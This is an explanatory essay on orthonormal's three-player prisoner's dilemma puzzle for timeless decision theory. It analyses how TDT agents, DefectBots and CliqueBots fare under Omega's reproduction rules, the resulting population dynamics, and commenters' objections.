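# "PD with Three Implies Chaos?": a three-player prisoner's dilemma for timeless decision theory

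## The three-player game and how a timeless agent plays it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if neither had. Theories of rational choice disagree about how to play it, which makes it a useful test of them. On 27 August 2011, orthonormal, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted a three-player version as a challenge to timeless decision theory (TDT), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for how a rational agent should choose. Agents that follow TDT and can read each other's source code do very well in two-player dilemmas. In the three-player version, they end up benefiting free riders, and a much cruder program displaces the TDT agents.

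The puzzle's title, "PD with Three Implies Chaos?", is a pun on *Period Three Implies Chaos* (Li and Yorke, 1975). Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous function from an interval to itself has a point that returns to its starting place after exactly three applications of the function, it also has points of every other period, and uncountably many points that never settle towards any cycle. The similarity is only in the title, because the populations in the puzzle settle down instead of behaving chaotically.

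### The two-player dilemma

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gives a version with money. Two strangers each send in one word, "cooperate" or "defect". If both cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If they differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does: $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. So both defect, and each gets $1 when they could have had $3. The general form, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, requires only an ordering of four payoffs, T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone, the reward for joint cooperation, the punishment for joint defection and the sucker's payoff.

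Another description of the same game extends more easily to three players. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview about games between programs, Oesterheld presents the dilemma as a choice between raising your own payoff by one and raising the other player's. It is a dilemma as long as the gift is worth more than what the giver passes up. With orthonormal's numbers, a player either keeps 2 or gives the other player 3. The payoffs are then 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for joint cooperation, 2 each for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone. This is Hofstadter's game with a slightly higher payoff for joint defection.

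An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding the other players' choices fixed, so it always defects in the dilemma. Hofstadter tried a twenty-player version on friends, and one of them, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over this reasoning but still could not get round it: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

Hofstadter thought Nagel was wrong. His players were all bright, all had the same letter, and were meant to decide by reason alone. He argued that if reasoning leads to an answer, it leads everyone to the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So the rational players would either all cooperate or all defect. Each was playing the other nineteen at once, so they would get $57 each if they all cooperated and $19 each if they all defected, which made cooperating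 the easy choice. He called this superrationality. Most of his friends did not reason this way, and five of the first seven replies he recounts were defections.

The argument works only if the other players reason as you do, and a letter from Scientific American is weak evidence that they do.

### What reading the source code changes

Programs can have much better evidence about each other if each gets the other's source code as input before it answers. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the one-shot game in this form. LaVictoire, one of the co-authors, introduced the work on LessWrong with the two simplest entrants: DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Both ignore their input. A program that uses its input can make its cooperation depend on what the opponent is going to do.

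Open code does not rescue CDT, at least not for an agent that is already in the game. Such an agent reads its opponent's program, takes the opponent's answer as given, and defects. For the purposes of the puzzle a CDT agent is just a DefectBot. (Someone choosing which program to *submit* is in a different position, because the other programs will read the submission and react to it. In that case even a causal reasoner may have grounds to send in something that can cooperate.)

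TDT changes the step where CDT holds everything else fixed. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates the idea with two pocket calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you learn that the Mars display reads 56,088, you also know what the Venus display reads, even though no signal has passed between them, because both depend on the same product. TDT likewise treats a decision as the output of a computation that may be running in more than one place. For each possible act, the agent supposes that its decision procedure outputs that act everywhere the procedure runs, and works out the consequences. It then picks the act with the highest expected payoff. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presents this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

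It is now easy to see what a TDT agent should do in the two-player game with orthonormal's numbers:

- Against DefectBot, the opponent's move does not depend on the agent's computation. Cooperating pays 0 and defecting pays 2, so it defects.
- Against CooperateBot, the opponent's move is just as fixed. Cooperating pays 3 and defecting pays 5, so it defects again.
- Against another TDT agent, one computation settles both moves. Joint cooperation pays 3 and joint defection pays 2, so it cooperates.

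A TDT agent avoids being exploited, defects against a program that would cooperate anyway, and achieves mutual cooperation with other TDT agents. Orthonormal therefore expected TDT to wipe out both bots in a two-player evolutionary contest with open code, and to beat or at least tie with any other decision theory.

TDT was not a finished algorithm in 2011, and the third case needs some care. Two TDT agents who each want money for themselves do not want the same thing, so strictly they are not running the same calculation. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper claims mutual cooperation only under certain circumstances, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists computations that reason about one another without exact simulation among the theory's gaps. But the game here is symmetric. It stays the same if the two agents and their payoffs are swapped, so the right answer for one is the right answer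 for the other. The three-player game has the same symmetry among its TDT agents, so superrationality alone is enough to work out what they do.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of TDT, grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent chooses a policy, meaning an act for every observation it might make, and it picks the one that looks best before it observes anything. In the three-player game, the observation is the code of the other two players. If the agent wants only children of its own, and its policy doesn't affect which opponents it meets, the best policy is to make the best response to each pair of opponents taken separately, and UDT and TDT agree. A commenter later denied the second condition.

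### Omega's rules

Omega, the all-powerful being that appears in many of these thought experiments, runs the game in rounds within a simulated population of agents. In each round, Omega picks three agents at random, wipes their memories, gives each the source code of the other two, and asks each privately whether it cooperates or defects.

All three agents decide simultaneously. If an agent defects, Omega creates 2 children of that agent. If it cooperates, Omega creates 3 children of *each of the other two* and none of the agent itself. The children are near-copies of their parent with the same decision theory. They join the population, where Omega may draw them in a later round, but the parent does not return.

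An agent's tally is 2 if it defects, plus 3 for every other player who cooperates. Defecting therefore always adds 2. Yet three cooperators leave 6 children each and three defectors leave only 2 each, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with one more player. It is simpler than the many-player dilemmas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that model a shared pasture, where the benefit arrives only once enough people cooperate. Omega's game has no threshold, so each agent that cooperates gives up 2 children and adds 6 in total to the other two tallies, whatever the others do.

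Each agent wants only to have as many immediate children as possible. It does not care about grandchildren, other agents with the same decision theory, or any other relatives in the simulation. This is an odd preference for a creature in an evolutionary contest, and orthonormal's follow-up six days later, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), returns to it. The stated reason for the preference was that orthonormal wanted any cooperation in the game to come from decision theory alone, and agents that valued their kin would have another motive to help one another.

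The memory wipe also removes reciprocity as a reason to cooperate. Players who remember earlier rounds can reward cooperation and punish defection, as the strategy Tit-for-Tat does by copying the partner's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod is known for showing how well such strategies do in repeated dilemmas. He was also one of the friends who received Hofstadter's letter, and in that one-shot game he defected without a qualm. Omega closes the remaining loophole by checking that nobody has hidden messages in the source code.

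### The choice, trio by trio

Take a population of TDT agents and DefectBots. A TDT agent that Omega picks will find itself in one of three situations.

If the other two are both DefectBots, neither will give it anything. Cooperating leaves it 0 children and defecting leaves it 2. It defects.

If a TDT agent plays with another TDT agent and a DefectBot, the DefectBot still gives it nothing, but the two TDT agents will make the same choice. Each receives 3 children from the other if both cooperate, and has only the 2 it made for itself if both defect, so they cooperate.

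If the others are both TDT agents, all three answer alike, and the comparison is 6 children against 2. They cooperate.

| Trio | What the TDT agents do | Children per TDT agent | Children per DefectBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 DefectBots | – | – | 2 | 6 |
| 1 TDT, 2 DefectBots | defect | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 TDT, 1 DefectBot | cooperate | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 TDT | cooperate | 6 | – | 18 |

The problem is in the third row, where the DefectBot keeps its own 2 children and collects 3 from each of the TDT agents. Its total of 8 is more than any TDT agent can get, even when both other players cooperate. If the two TDT agents had defected instead, everyone would have had 2. By cooperating, each of them gains one child while the free rider gains six, and their preferences give them no reason to object to the free rider's gain.

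This cannot happen with two players, because a TDT agent then has only one opponent and can fit its choice to that opponent. With three players, the agent makes a single choice that applies to both the copy and the defector, so it cannot cooperate with only one of them.

A commenter under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had found a two-player game with much the same flaw. The payoffs are 5 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when the players differ. A TDT agent has an even chance of facing another TDT agent or a CDT agent, and can't tell which. Cooperating is worth 2.5 on average, since it yields 5 against a TDT agent and 0 against a CDT agent. Defecting is worth 1, because a TDT opponent would defect too. So the TDT agent cooperates, and a CDT entrant facing it gets 6 where a TDT entrant would get 5. Yudkowsky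 replied that the example fell outside the class of problems he had designed TDT for, since the other players were responding to *how* an entrant decides and not just to what it decides, but he found the dilemma interesting. In Omega's game there is no such uncertainty, and the defector still exploits the TDT agents even though they can see exactly who it is.

The same reasoning applies to any third player whose answer does not depend on the TDT agents' computation. That player gives the same amount whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison. If m of the other two players are TDT agents, cooperating brings in 3m children and defecting brings in 2, so the agent cooperates whenever m is at least 1. With one other TDT agent, it therefore cooperates whether the third player is a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. With two CooperateBots, m is 0, so it defects and gets 8 children.

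The result also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a defector got 4 children for itself, while a cooperator still gave 3 to each of the others. The game would still be a dilemma, because each player would get 6 children if all three cooperated and 4 if all three defected. But a TDT agent with only one fellow TDT agent in the trio would get 3 children if the two of them cooperated and 4 if they defected, so it would defect, and the free rider would get nothing extra. TDT agents tolerate a defector in orthonormal's game because each gets one more child from a single fellow's cooperation than it gives up by cooperating.

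### CliqueBot

Orthonormal set them against CliqueBot, which cooperates only if every other player is also a CliqueBot. The two-player version, which LaVictoire dates to the 1980s at the latest, compares its own source code with the code it receives and cooperates if the two are identical. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, credits the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz with showing in 2004 that cooperation is an equilibrium when both players submit this program. But LaVictoire points out that if two people write the same idea in slightly different code, their programs will defect against each other. Omega's children are near-copies, not exact copies, so in the three-player game CliqueBot has to recognise the kind of program it faces rather than the exact text.

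CliqueBot behaves like DefectBot in every trio except one made up entirely of CliqueBots, where each player leaves 6 children. Like DefectBot, it leaves 8 children when it free-rides on a pair of TDT agents.

By the agents' own standard, CliqueBot has no obvious advantage over TDT. Either kind of agent has 2 children when it plays two DefectBots and 6 when all three players are of its kind. When two agents of the same kind play one DefectBot, each TDT agent has 3 children, while each CliqueBot has 2. But the DefectBot has 8 children when it plays two TDT agents and 2 when it plays two CliqueBots, and Omega puts those children back into the population too.

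## What happens to the populations: free riders and cliques

An agent's *expected children* is the average number of children it leaves when Omega picks it. This average depends on how many children the agent leaves in each kind of trio and how often each kind comes up, given the population's current mix. A kind of agent gains share when its expected children are above the population's average and loses share when they are below it. Orthonormal set the main results as exercises for readers and later posted an answer key.

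### TDT agents and DefectBots

Suppose a fraction y of a very large population are TDT agents and the rest are DefectBots. A DefectBot always makes 2 children for itself. It gets 6 more only if both other players are TDT agents, which happens with probability y². Its expected number of children is therefore 2 + 6y².

A TDT agent leaves 6 children if both of the others are TDT agents (probability y²), 3 if exactly one is (probability 2y(1 − y)), and 2 if neither is (probability (1 − y)²). On average, it leaves 2 + 2y + 2y² children.

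The TDT agent's lead is the difference between the two, 2y − 4y². It is positive when y is below 1/2, zero at 1/2 and negative above.

A TDT agent has 1 more child than a DefectBot would in its place if exactly one of the other two players is a TDT agent, and 2 fewer if both are. At y = 1/2, the first case is twice as common as the second, so the two effects balance.

The population also returns to the even mix after a disturbance. If TDT agents fall to 40%, DefectBots rarely meet a pair of them to exploit, while a TDT agent still meets exactly one other TDT agent fairly often. The TDT agents then have 3.12 expected children and the DefectBots 2.96, so the TDT share rises. If TDT agents rise to 60%, DefectBots meet exploitable pairs more often and have 4.16 expected children to the TDT agents' 3.92, so the TDT share falls.

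None of this happens with two players. A TDT agent then has 2 + y expected children and a DefectBot always has 2, so the TDT agents lead at every mix and take over. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) explain this kind of difference in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, a review of such models. With two strategies and two players, one strategy's lead over the other is a linear function of its share, so it can change sign at most once. With three players it is quadratic and can change sign up to twice.

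### Counting by rounds

Orthonormal's second exercise asks how many new agents each side gains per round when the population starts half and half. The answer key averages over the possible trios. Omega picks 0, 1, 2 or 3 TDT agents with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. In these cases, the DefectBots gain 6, 4, 8 and 0 new agents, and the TDT agents gain 0, 2, 6 and 18. Each side therefore gains 5.25 on average. The formulas above give the same result, because at y = 1/2 an agent of either kind has 3.5 expected children and Omega picks an average of 1.5 agents of each kind per round.

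The two sides do equally well only if Omega can pick the same agent more than once for a trio. If it picks three different agents, a TDT agent has one fewer TDT agent to meet than a DefectBot does, so the DefectBots do slightly better. With 100 agents of each kind, the averages are about 5.26 for the DefectBots and 5.23 for the TDT agents. With only three of each, they are 5.7 and 4.5.

Counting by rounds can mislead when the sides are unequal, because the larger side gains more new agents even while its share is falling. At 60% TDT, a round produces about 7.06 new TDT agents and 4.99 new DefectBots. But 7.06 is only 58.6% of the total, so the newcomers pull the TDT share down. (Omega also removes the three parents, but on average it removes each kind in proportion to its share, so that doesn't tilt the balance.)

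Orthonormal argues that the DefectBots do real damage, since TDT agents in the even mix reproduce at "less than 30%" of the rate they would in a population of TDT agents alone. Together they produce 5.25 new TDT agents per round instead of 18, or about 29%. Much of that drop comes from Omega picking half as many TDT agents. The number of children per TDT agent picked also falls substantially, from 6 to 3.5, or 58% of the original. This per-agent figure better measures what an individual TDT agent loses, since each agent cares only about its own children.

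### From the heuristic to a proof

The third exercise is to prove that the ratio of the two kinds tends to 1 with probability 1. The answer key uses a differential equation to model the changing share and finds a stable point at 1/2. Orthonormal admits that this "isn't a rigorous proof". The real process is random, and a differential equation alone can't rule out a long run of bad luck that leaves TDT agents as a vanishing fraction of the population forever.

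Two theorems in Renlund (2010), *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, can close the gap. They apply to two-colour versions of Pólya's urn, in which someone draws balls from an urn and puts back more balls according to the colours drawn. Omega's game is one of these versions. Both theorems use the *drift*, which is the average change in a colour's share from its present value. Here the drift of the TDT share is 6y²(1 − y)(1 − 2y), divided by the size of the population.

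The first theorem implies that, with probability 1, the share settles at 0, 1/2 or 1, the three points where the drift is zero. The second theorem rules out settling at an endpoint if the drift pushes the share away from it, the random fluctuations shrink fast enough near it, and the number of agents of the rare kind grows without limit.

All of these conditions hold. The drift is positive just above 0 and negative just below 1. The fluctuations shrink because a round can shift the share much only if Omega picks one of the rare agents. Every agent picked, of either kind, leaves at least 2 children. Neither kind can therefore die out, and both keep growing as Omega keeps picking them. That leaves only 1/2, so the claim in the exercise is correct as long as the population starts with at least one agent of each kind.

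### Other payoffs

The even split results from the particular numbers orthonormal chose. In a second example, defecting gives an agent 200 children of its own and cooperating gives each of the others 201. Orthonormal reports that DefectBots then end up outnumbering TDT agents 100 to 1.

The post has no general formula, but the same steps produce one. Say that a defector makes a children for itself and a cooperator gives b to each other player, with b greater than a. A TDT agent still cooperates whenever it has at least one fellow in the trio. Compared with a DefectBot in the same seat, it is b − a ahead when it has one fellow and a behind when it has two. Setting 2y(1 − y)(b − a) equal to ay² gives a TDT share of

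y = 2(b − a)/(2b − a).

The TDT share of the population is 1/2 for payoffs of 2 and 3, and 1/101 for 200 and 201, which matches orthonormal's ratio of 100 DefectBots to 1 TDT agent. There are always 2(b − a)/a TDT agents per DefectBot, so the ratio depends on how much a TDT agent gains by cooperating with one other TDT agent when the third player is a free rider. With payoffs of 200 and 201, it gains 1 child on top of 200, and the free rider gets 402.

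Now lower the gift from 201 to 199. A single fellow's gift is then worth less than defecting, so a TDT agent cooperates only when it has two fellows, and it leaves 398 children there. DefectBots never receive anything and always leave 200 children. TDT agents leave 200 or 398, and they drive the DefectBots out. The same happens whenever b lies between a/2 and a. (Below a/2, cooperation doesn't pay even in a trio of TDT agents, and they behave exactly like DefectBots.)

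| Defector's own children (a) | Cooperator's gift to each other player (b) | TDT share in the long run | Expected children there | Expected children if all were TDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 199 | 100% | 398 | 398 |
| 200 | 201 | 1% | 200.04 | 402 |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 3.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 89% | 17.8 | 20 |

Making the gift 1% more generous thus reduces the TDT agents from the whole population to about one agent in a hundred, and almost all the benefit of cooperation is lost. Increasing the gift further helps them again.

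### CliqueBots enter

Orthonormal's fourth exercise adds CliqueBots to the population. Populations with three decision theories are usually hard to analyse, because one agent's choice may depend on how a second agent would treat a third. Here two of the three kinds follow fixed rules without predicting anyone, so the arithmetic stays simple.

Let z be the CliqueBots' share. A CliqueBot leaves 4 more children than a DefectBot would if both of the other players are CliqueBots, and otherwise does exactly as well. The expected children are:

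- DefectBot: 2 + 6y²
- CliqueBot: 2 + 6y² + 4z²
- TDT agent: 2 + 2y + 2y²

The TDT formula hasn't changed, because a TDT agent gets nothing from a CliqueBot or a DefectBot. CliqueBots beat DefectBots in every mix that contains any CliqueBots.

TDT agents do better than CliqueBots only where 4y² + 4z² is less than 2y. On a graph with y along the bottom and z up the side, this region is a half-disc of radius 1/4, centred on a mix of three-quarters DefectBots, one-quarter TDT agents and no CliqueBots. It covers π/16, or about a fifth, of all possible mixes, so the answer key has the right location but is wrong to call the region "tiny". TDT agents can be ahead even when CliqueBots make up nearly 25% of the population.

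| DefectBots | TDT agents | CliqueBots | Children per DefectBot | Children per TDT agent | Children per CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 10% | 2.38 | 2.63 | 2.42 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.67 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | – | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.06 | 2.22 | 4.62 |

Although the region is large, the TDT agents' lead there is temporary. Every mix in it has at least 39% DefectBots, but DefectBots always have the fewest expected children of the three types there, so their share falls until the population leaves the region. The process can't stall with CliqueBots dwindling to nothing while DefectBots survive, because CliqueBots always increase relative to DefectBots.

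The population also cannot re-enter the region. On its edge, TDT agents and CliqueBots have equal expected children, and both have more than the DefectBots, so both shares grow by the same factor k, which is above 1. This multiplies 4y² + 4z² by k² but 2y only by k, which puts the CliqueBots ahead. Outside the region, CliqueBots have more expected children than either other kind, and their share rises towards 100%.

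By then they each leave 6 children, as many as TDT agents would in a population of their own, while a lone newcomer of either of the other two kinds leaves only 2.

### A very slow start

This can take an extremely long time if CliqueBots start out rare, because they cooperate only when three of them meet. If they make up 1% of the population, a CliqueBot that Omega picks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being grouped with two others, so it averages only 0.0004 more children than a DefectBot. TDT agents at 1% of a population of DefectBots lead by about 0.02 children, some fifty times as much, because it takes only two of them to cooperate.

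If CliqueBots enter at 1% when the other two kinds have reached their even balance, the differential equation implies that the ratio of CliqueBots to DefectBots rises by about 0.01% each time the population doubles. The ratio would take more than 3,000 population doublings to double. CliqueBots would still take over eventually, but too slowly for anyone running the contest on a real computer to see it. If they start as a third of the population, the takeover is fast enough to observe.

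*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which applies the same kind of dynamics to two-player games between programs, also has to allow for the slow growth of programs that tie with the rest of the population but do better against their own copies. If such a program is still growing from a share below one in a thousand, the simulation runs to 10 million units of time, or a billion if necessary, to determine where the population is heading.

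The slow start also makes the fourth exercise harder to prove than the third. *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes* (Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès, 2004) extends the urn results to populations with any number of kinds. Its theorems imply that the CliqueBots take over with some positive probability. Orthonormal claims that they do so with probability 1, and proving this requires ruling out the population getting stuck near the even mix of TDT agents and DefectBots. The paper's theorem for ruling out unstable resting points covers only those where every kind is present and where small departures grow exponentially. The even mix has no CliqueBots, and a small number of them grows far more slowly than exponentially. Orthonormal's claim is very plausible, but the answer key's argument for it is heuristic.

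### When CliqueBots do not take over

The post doesn't mention that the CliqueBots' victory also depends on the payoffs. If b is between a/2 and a, TDT agents and CliqueBots each cooperate only when all three players are of their own kind. Both beat DefectBots, and whichever of the two starts out more common drives out the other.

More surprisingly, TDT agents also survive when the gifts are very large. Suppose a defector has 2 children and a cooperator gives 10 to each of the other players. In a population of 87% TDT agents and 13% CliqueBots, each kind then has about 17.4 expected children, and the mix is stable. If CliqueBots become more common than this, they spend more of their time in mixed trios where they receive nothing from the others, while a TDT agent needs only one other TDT agent in its trio to receive 10. DefectBots can't invade, because they would have only about 17.1 expected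 children. CliqueBots still take over if they start with a large enough share, about 43% when there are no DefectBots. Such coexistence becomes possible once b is more than about 3.4 times a, and orthonormal's values of 3 and 2 are well short of that.

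## Why the timeless agents lose: the answers and the objections

Orthonormal's exercises lead up to the question of why TDT agents lose the contest if it is fair to them. Many readers found the intended answer. Each TDT agent tries to have as many immediate children as it can, and succeeds. But the contest ranks decision theories by their share of the population many generations later, which none of the agents was trying to affect.

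One commenter objected that the TDT agents would have far more children in the long run if they all became CliqueBots. Another replied that it would be their descendants who had more children, which the agents don't care about. A third added that the agents would also make more paperclips if they became paperclip maximisers, but that isn't what they want either.

Orthonormal's follow-up, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, concedes the "sleight of hand" and adds that the puzzle depends on its evolutionary setting. If Omega rewarded the agents with something other than children, a free rider's winnings would not add free riders to the population, and tolerating free riders would be the best policy in the long run too.

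### Agents that care about distant descendants

The commenter JGWeissman gave the solution orthonormal had in mind. TDT agents that care about all their descendants want a population with plenty of TDT agents to cooperate with, so they cooperate when all three players are TDT agents and defect whenever the trio includes a DefectBot.

If TDT agents make up a share y of the population, such an agent leaves 6 children with probability y² and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 4y². DefectBots never receive anything and always leave 2. The TDT agents therefore average more children than DefectBots in every mix and take over. In an even mix, they at first average 3 children instead of the 3.5 they would get by tolerating free riders, but they leave 6 once they are the whole population.

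The intended answer depends on both far-sightedness and TDT. When two TDT agents refuse to feed a free rider, each leaves 2 children instead of 3, so each line of descent is a third smaller. Their refusal also leaves six fewer DefectBots in a population of perhaps millions, which helps every TDT agent slightly, but the refusing agents' own descendants get almost none of the benefit. Refusing is worthwhile only if an agent treats its choice as settling what TDT agents do in every such trio, now and later. TDT agents do reason this way.

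Against CliqueBots, far-sighted TDT agents get what the follow-up calls "at least a fair fight". Both kinds now cooperate only in trios made up entirely of their own kind, so either group averages 2 + 4z² children when its share of the population is z, and the larger group wins. For example, if 60% of the population are TDT agents and 40% are CliqueBots, the TDT agents average 3.44 children and the CliqueBots 2.64.

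The follow-up says all this is right only "in a heuristic sense", because it fails if the agents expect the game to end soon or care much less about later generations than about the next one. *Decision Theory Paradox: Answer Key*, which orthonormal posted three days later, makes the same exception for a known end date.

Tolerating free riders throughout is the better choice only when the end is very near. Suppose every agent plays once per generation, the population starts evenly split between TDT agents and DefectBots, and each TDT agent wants as many descendants as possible in the last generation. With two generations to go, tolerating free riders throughout gives a TDT agent 12.25 grandchildren on average, while refusing them in the first generation gives it 11.76. With three to go, refusing them twice and then tolerating them gives it 46.2 great-grandchildren, while tolerating them throughout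 gives it 42.9.

Orthonormal wrote the follow-up mainly to defend consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics often describe dilemmas in which a consequentialist seems bound to do something that would be disastrous in the long run or if everyone did it. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy traveller and use his organs to save five patients. Orthonormal replies that such arguments assume a consequentialist who is short-sighted or who follows CDT. A surgeon using TDT would consider that people can work out what such surgeons do and would then avoid hospitals. The puzzle supports only the part of this reply about short-sightedness, because the agents that lose in it already use TDT.

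### A number or a share?

A commenter on the answer key thought that short-sightedness was only part of the fault. The agents try to maximise their number of children, but winning depends on their proportion of the population. An agent that leaves X + 1 offspring and ends up in a minority loses to one that leaves X and dominates, even if X + 1 was the most it could achieve. The commenter proposed that agents should instead maximise the proportion of copies of themselves in the next generation. In this game, correcting either fault would be enough, because both corrections lead to the same actions, but in some variants the agents would need both.

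The first claim is nearly right. In a trio of two TDT agents and a DefectBot, the next generation has 6 TDT agents and 8 DefectBots if the TDT agents cooperate, and 4 and 2 if they defect. Cooperating gives TDT agents a larger share of the population than defecting only when they make up less than a quarter of it. An agent that looks just one generation ahead but cares about the TDT share will therefore cooperate despite the free rider below that threshold and defect above it. This policy keeps TDT agents ahead of DefectBots in every mix.

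| TDT share | TDT lead over DefectBots if they tolerate free riders | TDT lead if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | −1.44 | 3.24 |

Far-sighted agents that know the population's mix should also tolerate free riders while the agents themselves are rare. TDT agents that start as 1% of a population, with DefectBots making up the rest, need about 1,800 doublings of the population to reach 25% if they never tolerate free riders, but only about 80 if they tolerate them until then.

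This also improves their chances against CliqueBots. Suppose TDT agents and CliqueBots each start at 1% of the population and the rest are DefectBots. When the TDT agents reach a quarter of the population, the CliqueBots are still at 1% or less. The TDT agents can then stop tolerating free riders and win as the larger group. The fight in the follow-up is fair only if the TDT agents refuse free riders from the start.

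However, if the agents care about the share, and "copies of yourself" includes other TDT agents' children, then they have the kind of concern for relatives that orthonormal deliberately ruled out. Caring about one's own distant descendants doesn't break that rule as directly.

The commenter gave no example of a variant where both corrections are needed, but the two goals can conflict. Suppose TDT agents can either drive out a rival and leave 6 children each per generation, or live alongside it and leave 7 while the rival leaves 8. After ten generations, the second policy gives each original TDT agent about 282 million descendants instead of 60 million. But if the two sides started with equal numbers, TDT agents now make up only about 21% of the population. A far-sighted agent that maximizes its number of descendants will choose to live alongside the rival and will lose by the contest's standard.

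No such conflict arises with DefectBots in Omega's game. Whenever the gift is worth more than what a defector makes for itself, TDT agents leave fewer children in their stable mix with DefectBots than they would alone, so dominating the population also gives them more descendants. The commenter's diagnosis is still more general, because the underlying fault is a mismatch between the agents' goal and the score, which here takes the form of short-sightedness.

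### Douglas Knight's objection

Douglas Knight, another commenter, questioned the answer to the first exercise, that a TDT agent cooperates whenever at least one other player is a TDT agent. The proof takes each trio separately and treats the agent's opponents as given. But Omega runs one trio at a time and adds the children to the population before picking the next trio, so most agents wait while the population changes. In an even mix of TDT agents and DefectBots, half of the original agents are still waiting when the population has grown more than fivefold.

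By then, the opponents an agent is likely to meet depend on how earlier TDT agents, which used the same decision procedure, treated free riders. So an agent can't choose a policy for each trio separately, even if it wants only immediate children. To solve Exercise 1, it first has to work out how the population will change, which is the subject of the later exercises.

Knight guessed that agents who simply want the highest expected number of children would probably still tolerate free riders. But for a large population, the differential equation implies that they would do better to refuse, unless TDT agents are rare. Suppose the population starts as an even mix of TDT agents and DefectBots, and all TDT agents follow the same policy. If they tolerate free riders, the mix stays even, and before Omega has picked anyone, each TDT agent can expect 3.5 children. If they refuse, each can expect about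 4.4, because there will probably be fewer DefectBots by the time its turn comes. If only 1% of the population are DefectBots at the start, the figures are about 5.5 for tolerating and 6.0 for refusing.

Knight also argued that the answer depends on how much the agents value each extra child, not just on whether they prefer more children to fewer. In his example, a defector always leaves one child, but cooperation in round N is worth N children. If everyone cooperates, the population grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. The chance that Omega picks a particular agent in round N then falls so fast that the agent may never get a turn. If everyone defects, the population stays constant and Omega eventually picks everyone. Sufficiently cautious agents would therefore defect, because that makes one child certain.

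At first orthonormal denied that the puzzle was underspecified, but then compared Knight's point to Parfit's Hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he can tell that you will pay him once there. A CDT agent that has reached safety gains nothing by paying, so the driver leaves it behind. A TDT agent would pay, so it gets the ride. Similarly, being an agent that refuses free riders affects which trios you end up in. Orthonormal conceded that "the simple calculation doesn't actually suffice" and added a note to the answer key.

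It remains unclear what a TDT agent would do. Orthonormal pointed out that the first agents Omega picks get no benefit from earlier refusals, and that if they tolerate free riders, later agents may have no reason to refuse them. The problem resembles Counterfactual Mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you are the kind of agent that pays on tails. A TDT agent that has seen tails keeps its money, because paying can no longer gain it anything. A UDT agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss. In the three-player game, a UDT agent likewise chooses its policy before it sees its trio, so in the even mix it should refuse free riders. TDT and UDT agents may therefore act differently here, although they act the same way if each trio stands alone.

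Knight suggested a version in which the trio-by-trio answer does hold. Omega divides the whole population into trios, has them all play, and makes their children the next generation. An original agent's policy then can't affect whom it meets. Knight complained that such agents care only about the first generation, which makes the exercises about later ones seem out of place. This is the mismatch between goal and score, described another way. Earlier agents with the same procedure helped to produce the mix that later agents are born into, so the answer holds for later agents only if they take that mix as given.

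Another commenter noted that a TDT agent wants whichever opponents will leave it the most children. That goal differs from winning the contest, even where Knight's objection leads the agent to refuse free riders. The agent gets 8 children from a trio with two CooperateBots and only 6 from a trio of TDT agents, so it might want to keep CooperateBots around to exploit, even if its own kind died out as a result. Orthonormal called this "a seriously sick idea" and doubted that anyone could make it work. The payoffs support that doubt, because an agent that takes 8 children from such a trio leaves each CooperateBot with only 3, which reduces the supply of CooperateBots to exploit.

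### No program wins everywhere

Some defeats are only weak evidence about the quality of a decision theory. A commenter described two versions of CliqueBot, each of which cooperates only with its own version. Once either version makes up almost the whole population, it keeps out any rare newcomer, as the original CliqueBots do. No program can belong to both cliques, so none can win in every population.

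The same commenter described a program that finds the largest integer in its opponent's code and cooperates if that integer is greater than a randomly drawn number. There is no best program to enter against it, because another program could always contain a larger integer.

Orthonormal's original post allowed for such cases, explaining that TDT can "tie" with a rival, meaning that whichever starts as the majority wins. But short-sighted TDT agents lose ground even when they start as the majority. With 99% of the population to the CliqueBots' 1%, they average 5.94 children and the CliqueBots average 7.88. The existence of rival cliques would excuse TDT agents for failing to spread from a small minority, but it doesn't excuse them for losing a majority.

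### Adding CooperateBots

CliqueBots can lose in a more mixed population because they cooperate only with one another. The follow-up credits a commenter named Jack with an example. When two CliqueBots play one CooperateBot, each CliqueBot defects and leaves 5 children, 2 from defecting and 3 from the CooperateBot's cooperation. Two far-sighted TDT agents in the same position can cooperate, because a CooperateBot is no threat to them, and each leaves 6.

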